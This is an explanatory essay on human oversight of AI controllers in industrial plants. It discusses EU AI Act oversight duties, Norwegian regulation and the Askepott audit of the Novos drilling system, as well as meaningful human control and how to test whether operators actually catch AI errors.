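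Arguably, companies should go further and never rely on a handover, even when operators seem to have enough time to take over. Stig Ole Johnsen, a researcher at the Norwegian university NTNU, says in Ocean Autonomy Cluster's article that people have to step in when they are least engaged. If so, a company should design the plant to remain safe when nobody responds, and treat a successful intervention as extra protection. DNV (2024), a Norwegian risk-management company, takes a similar approach to AI in the petroleum industry. Its diagram of safeguards includes manual override as well as independent detection of unsafe conditions, independent control functions and safety functions.

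The argument is convincing for dangers that engineers can foresee and detect. Suppose the tank's inlet switch works again and fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the operator is too slow once in 44 times, and the two fail independently, the tank overflows about once in 4,400 such events, compared with once in 44 with the operator alone.

Automatic protection cannot replace the operator everywhere. It may share a faulty sensor with the controls, as the alarms at Buncefield did, and an automatic shutdown can lead to a restart as dangerous as the one at Texas City. Cayeux and colleagues considered designing a drilling system that would never need human help. They thought such a system might be necessary in space, where distance makes intervention impractical, but kept the driller as a fallback because a driller is always available on a rig.

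An automatic shutdown may also leave the operator with a plant that is still dangerous. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically within seconds, but its fuel kept producing heat and needed cooling. The operators then cut the emergency water supply.

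## What do regulators require of human oversight?

Regulators want people to remain in charge because automatic protection cannot deal with everything, even though operators can make an accident worse, as they did at Three Mile Island. When AI runs part of a plant, regulators usually require human oversight, which means that people can monitor the AI system and overrule or stop it. This protects the plant only if someone notices a mistake in time, and inspectors will find that much harder to check than a stop button.

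### What the EU AI Act demands

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. If a power company buys a learned controller from a control-system maker, the maker is the provider and the power company is the deployer. A company that later changes the controller substantially by retraining it may become a provider itself.

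Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the operator who oversees it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, such as the range of inflows on which engineers trained a tank's controller, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
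- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it does
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Articles 13 and 26 add duties before and during use:

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Writes instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures | Follows the instructions |
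| Oversight | Builds in oversight measures where technically feasible, and specifies any that the deployer must add | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| During use | Collects data on how the system performs | Monitors the system, keeps its logs for at least six months, and suspends use and reports if it presents a serious risk |

Deployers who are employers must also tell workers and their representatives before they introduce a high-risk system at the workplace.

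The requirements cover most of what an operator needs, including authority, which companies can easily overlook. But the Act sets no minimum for the share of errors the overseer must catch or for the time allowed to catch them. If a company gave a trained operator a stop button and four units to supervise, it would be debatable whether this counted as effective oversight.

### Which plants the Act covers

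An industrial AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as being a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Second, it may be a safety component of certain products covered by product-safety law, such as pressure equipment or equipment for explosive atmospheres, if an independent body has to assess the product before sale.

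The term "safety component" excludes many systems. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. An AI system that detects dangerous pressure in a gas network would fit this description. A learned controller that keeps a power station's boiler on target is harder to classify, because the station needs a controller of this kind to run. However, the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers health and safety.

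Annex III also leaves out most manufacturing. A chemical plant like the one at Yokkaichi supplies none of the listed services, so in Europe its learned controller would be high-risk only under the product-safety route. The same applies to most oil refineries and steelworks, even though an explosion there can kill as many people as one at a gas plant.

It is uncertain whether AI used in drilling counts as high-risk under the Act. Johnsen and Aminoff (2024), in *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to Ensure Safety in Automation*, write only that AI in process control, drilling and safety instrumented systems "might be designated as high-risk". Norway is not an EU member, but Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024), in *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, expect that petroleum companies running infrastructure critical to the EU's gas supply will have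 to prepare for the Act.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the product-safety route. Systems placed on the market before those dates generally remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a controller installed in 2026 could run for years without having to meet Article 14.

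Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, question in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* whether the Act suits industrial accidents at all. They argue that its concept of risk concerns threats to human and societal values, whereas engineers use a different concept for fires, explosions and spills. This criticism is only partly fair, since Article 14 mentions health and safety alongside fundamental rights. But the Act classifies a system mainly by its use, while accident analysts consider what would happen at a particular plant if the system and the plant's other protections failed together.

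### Norway's rules for any technology

Norway regulates offshore safety by setting goals. According to the Norwegian Government's *The HSE regime in the Norwegian petroleum industry*, the rules are strict about what companies must achieve but let them choose how to achieve it, and the companies are responsible for the level of safety. The rules already apply to AI because they do not depend on the technology used. Havtil, the offshore regulator, adds that a company remains responsible for the risk when it buys a finished AI product, even one the supplier developed for another industry.

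Havtil distinguishes AI that affects safety indirectly, such as decision support, from AI in systems that protect the plant directly, such as emergency shutdown. But in Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective*, Torleif Husebø, who leads its work on process integrity, says that there is only a small step between optimising drilling and critically affecting safety. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* (Bergh, 2025) presents AI's influence on major-accident risk as Havtil's main issue for 2025.

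The report by Markussen and colleagues, which Havtil commissioned from the risk-management company DNV, starts from a principle in Havtil's rules that no single failure or mistake may have unacceptable consequences. Independent barriers must therefore stop an AI error from becoming an accident. A person who overrides the AI is one such barrier, but only if they notice that something is wrong.

Markussen and colleagues give several reasons why people may not notice an AI error. The software may not raise an alarm when the AI meets a situation outside its training. Process readings can reveal the problem, but a faulty sensor may mislead both the AI and the operator. Small deviations are also hard to see, which is dangerous in a plant that runs close to its limits. To detect an error from the readings, an operator needs enough time and a deep understanding of the process. Markussen and colleagues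 consider this understanding more important in most cases than insight into how the AI works. This fits the finding that process displays helped operators in a nuclear simulator.

Markussen and colleagues also identify a weakness in the barrier approach. They do not expect AI in safety functions soon, because Havtil's rules refer to very strict standards for software there. Standards for control software are less strict, because a separate safety function is supposed to catch its errors. This works when a simple measurement can reveal the danger. For example, a switch at 3.5 metres will stop a tank from overfilling whatever the AI does. But if a drilling system underestimates the chance of a stuck pipe, all readings may stay within their limits until the pipe sticks. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry explore ways to detect unsafe conditions automatically and independently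 of the AI, instead of relying on people to notice them.

### What auditors found on a drilling rig

The best public account of oversight in practice is *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), by Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, now called Havtil. In March 2022, its auditors examined Novos, the automated drilling system on the Askepott, a mobile rig that the contractor KCA Deutag operated for Equinor. The companies expected drillers to monitor Novos and intervene when necessary, but the auditors found that in several cases the system did not present information in a way that let drillers intervene effectively.

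The auditors recorded seven breaches of the regulations. One concerned how Equinor had tested the technology. Equinor had tested hardware, software and technical connections, but could not point to any criteria for human or operational factors, except that users had taken part. It had planned to evaluate Novos after the first three mobile rigs but did not. By the time of the audit, at least eight installations used the system, and some drilling contracts had required it since 2018.

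The other six breaches concerned KCA Deutag. Novos and the older control system showed the same quantities, such as the weight on the drill bit, in different ways. Some drillers said they lost their "feel" for the well, or found it hard to "remember" it, when they monitored more and drilled less. Many alarms in Novos had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. Other suppliers' programs running inside Novos could not use its alarms, so if one of these programs detected a fault, the driller depended on a telephone call from shore.

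Drillers switched to manual when they doubted the automation or when it worked too slowly to meet performance targets, some of which managers tracked to two decimal places. The crew therefore changed modes often, but had little awareness of the risks of doing so. The company had planned a measure to deal with these risks and then cancelled it.

Training could not make up for the design. The courses were incomplete, the company set no skill level for completing them, and drillers could go for long periods without using the system. Work instructions explained how to set Novos up but not what the driller should do while it ran. DNV had pointed out problems with the displays in 2019. KCA Deutag closed the matter after the supplier promised to fix them in later upgrades, but the upgrades before the audit made mostly minor changes to the graphics.

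Audits are designed to find breaches, so this one cannot show whether Novos made drilling more or less safe than manual control. It does show that problems familiar from laboratory experiments occurred together on a working rig. An October 2021 audit of the Transocean Enabler, another rig working for Equinor, had produced six similar findings. Havtil lists them as weaknesses in follow-up, competence, analysis, the organisation of work, procedures and alarms. Both rigs worked for Equinor, so the two audits may not represent the whole industry.

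Three of the four Askepott auditors, Bergh, Teigen and Dørum, later wrote *Human performance and automated operations* (2024), a paper on automation from the regulator's point of view. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) cites its conclusion that companies pay too little attention to human factors when they develop and use systems. Teigen says in Drilling Contractor (2023), "You can only train people so much. It needs to work intuitively, as well."

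The Askepott audit shows a strength and a weakness of Norway's approach. The regulator could act against poor oversight without a special law on AI. But nobody outside the companies had to approve the human side of the system beforehand, so the regulator recorded the problems only after Equinor had adopted the system widely. Havtil also audited the onshore control room for Equinor's Valemon field in March 2026 and found five breaches, which according to Offshore raised concerns about the reliability of monitoring.

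### Counting operators, and advice without force

The United States takes a more prescriptive approach to nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staffing rule requires a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two licensed senior operators and two other licensed operators on site during every shift. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, with another licensed person at the controls. In an emergency, a senior operator can approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety requires it.

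An inspector can check compliance with this rule by counting operators and checking their licences. The rule also prevents a company from quietly giving one operator more reactors. But the number of licensed operators does not show what they can do in an emergency, and the operators at Three Mile Island were licensed.

The Commission can accept other arrangements if a company supports them with evidence. In 2021 it approved a plan by the reactor developer NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. NuScale had tested the plan with crews in a simulator. Such trials are a more direct check on oversight than a fixed number of operators, although a simulator cannot reproduce years of uneventful supervision.

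For most other industries, the nearest American equivalent is voluntary guidance, which no inspector can penalise a company for ignoring. In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises companies to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, decide who is responsible for it, keep humans overseeing it, and make sure it can fail safely. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It applies to many refineries and factories that Annex III leaves out.

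### The person as the last barrier

Ringstad and colleagues criticise current approaches to AI risk for relying too heavily on people as the "ultimate barrier". In their view, these approaches assume that oversight is possible without showing that it is. They suggest treating AI like any other part of a plant's protection. A company would identify each task that a person must do to prevent an accident, then ask how the AI could help or hinder that task at that particular plant.

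Suppose a company proposes an AI diagnosis aid for alarm floods. The aid might help operators find the cause sooner, which would strengthen the human barrier. But it might also use the same faulty gauge as the alarms, giving the operator two wrong sources that agree. The company would have to examine both possibilities before claiming any safety benefit. Ringstad and colleagues admit that they have not yet developed practical tools for this analysis. Their employer was the company that could not show auditors any human criteria for Novos, so a company can evidently have the right framework and still not use it.

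In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the practice of making an AI system sound safe by saying that it has a "human in the loop", without showing what difference the person makes. The term is modelled on greenwashing. The "human in the loop" label can also have legal advantages. They point out that a proposed EU law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, so suppliers had a reason to mention a person without explaining what that person did.

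Wilson and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that make decisions about people, and they think the image of a loop is wrong for those systems. They accept that it fits machines under supervisory control, because measurements reach the person and the person's commands return to the machine. Saying that a control-room operator is "in the loop" can therefore be accurate but misleading. The drillers on the Askepott were in the loop, since they could take manual control at any moment, but in several cases they lacked the information to know when to take control and what would happen if they did.

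### The case for meaningful human control

Advocates of meaningful human control accept much of this criticism but draw a different conclusion. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Johnsen and Park apply it to industry and define it as people's ability to control a whole system of humans, technology and organisation to avoid accidents, given human abilities and limits. In their view, oversight under the AI Act mainly requires that a person can monitor and intervene, while meaningful control also requires the company to create the conditions for them to do so effectively.

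At the design stage, the company should analyse each safety-critical task, decide what the operator needs to see for it, limit the number of alarms and test the result with users. It should match staffing to the workload in an emergency and deal with boredom on quiet shifts. It should avoid scheduling critical work at night, when alertness falls. Training should be based on the same task analysis. Where several suppliers are involved, the company in charge must check that each does its part.

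Operators also need time. Johnsen and Park suggest that a person typically needs between two and ten minutes to handle an unexpected situation. The upper figure comes from EEMUA's alarm guide, which allows for six high-priority alarms an hour. The lower figure comes from the 2009 airliner landing on the Hudson River, where the pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit. The figures are a useful warning against plans that give an operator 30 seconds, but neither measures how long plant operators take.

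A company can track whether people are ready for a technology as well as whether the technology is ready for use. Johnsen and Aminoff recommend an American standard with nine human readiness levels, which run from basic research on the users to monitoring how they perform in routine operation. They applied it to an autonomous ferry that had reached the demonstration stage, level 4 to 5 on the usual nine-level scale for technology, but had only partly met levels 1 and 2 on the human scale. This was partly because the project had done a lot of work with users without documenting it systematically. A similar comparison for Novos would have shown Equinor that technical tests alone did not justify installing it on eight rigs.

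Johnsen and Park based their conditions on research literature, accidents and interviews with experts, but did not compare plants that meet the conditions with plants that do not. Each condition is sensible, but a company could meet them all and still have operators who miss the AI's errors. Meaningful human control is therefore better than a stop button alone, but meeting its conditions does not establish whether oversight is feasible for a given system, which is the question Ringstad and colleagues raise.

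### Who answers for an accident

Suppose an AI controller overfills a vessel because a gauge has drifted. No alarm sounds, and the operator has four minutes to notice a small difference between two flows. If the vessel bursts, investigators can truthfully report that the operator had a stop button and did not press it. That finding would put responsibility on the person with the least influence over the gauge, the alarms and the AI's training.

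*Human control of AI systems* warns that people who supervise AI may shirk part of their responsibility for decisions. An operator who ignores a clear alarm because the AI seems confident has made a mistake that deserves attention, even if the system's design is also at fault.

Johnsen and Park would start the investigation with the sequence of events and what each person knew at the time. They would then look at local conditions such as fatigue, followed by the other barriers, the design, the organisation and the regulator. They argue that operators should not take the blame if the system or training was poor, or if they had less than three to ten minutes to understand the situation. They cite as a model the "just culture" in EU aviation law, which protects people from punishment for actions that match their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations.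 Petroleum Safety Authority Norway has found that investigations in its industry poorly analyse why people acted as they did, so companies there may often miss these lessons.

The Askepott audit is a good example of a regulator assigning responsibility before anyone is hurt. The regulator held Equinor responsible for qualifying the technology and KCA Deutag for the displays, alarms, risk assessments, procedures and training, and it did not blame a driller in any of its seven findings.

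### What would show that oversight works

Records of how often operators override an AI system are, on their own, weak evidence of whether human oversight works, because operators who have stopped checking the system override it less. Wilson and colleagues instead ask for evidence that the operator improves the results, which requires comparing them with the results of the same system running without an operator.

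For example, a company could simulate 40 AI errors with nobody supervising and find that 30 lead to harm. If only six lead to harm when operators supervise, the operators have prevented 24 harmful outcomes. The company must also count the cases in which operators overrule the AI when it is right. If two of these cause harm, supervision has prevented a net 22 harmful outcomes.

To cut accidents tenfold, like each protective layer in the earlier example, operators must miss no more than one AI error in ten. A company would need 29 independent tests without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that its operators do better than this, because operators who missed one in ten would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If they missed one error during testing, the company would need 46 tests in all. To show that they miss fewer than one in 100, it would need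 299 without a miss. Most companies could not run that many realistic tests, so they should be reluctant to claim that oversight cuts accidents more than tenfold.

Like the trials proposed earlier, these tests need long quiet periods and unannounced errors. They should involve the plant's own operators, at normal staffing levels, on both day and night shifts. Some errors should set off no alarm, and some should come from a sensor that the AI and the operator share. The company should repeat the tests after retraining the AI or changing its display.
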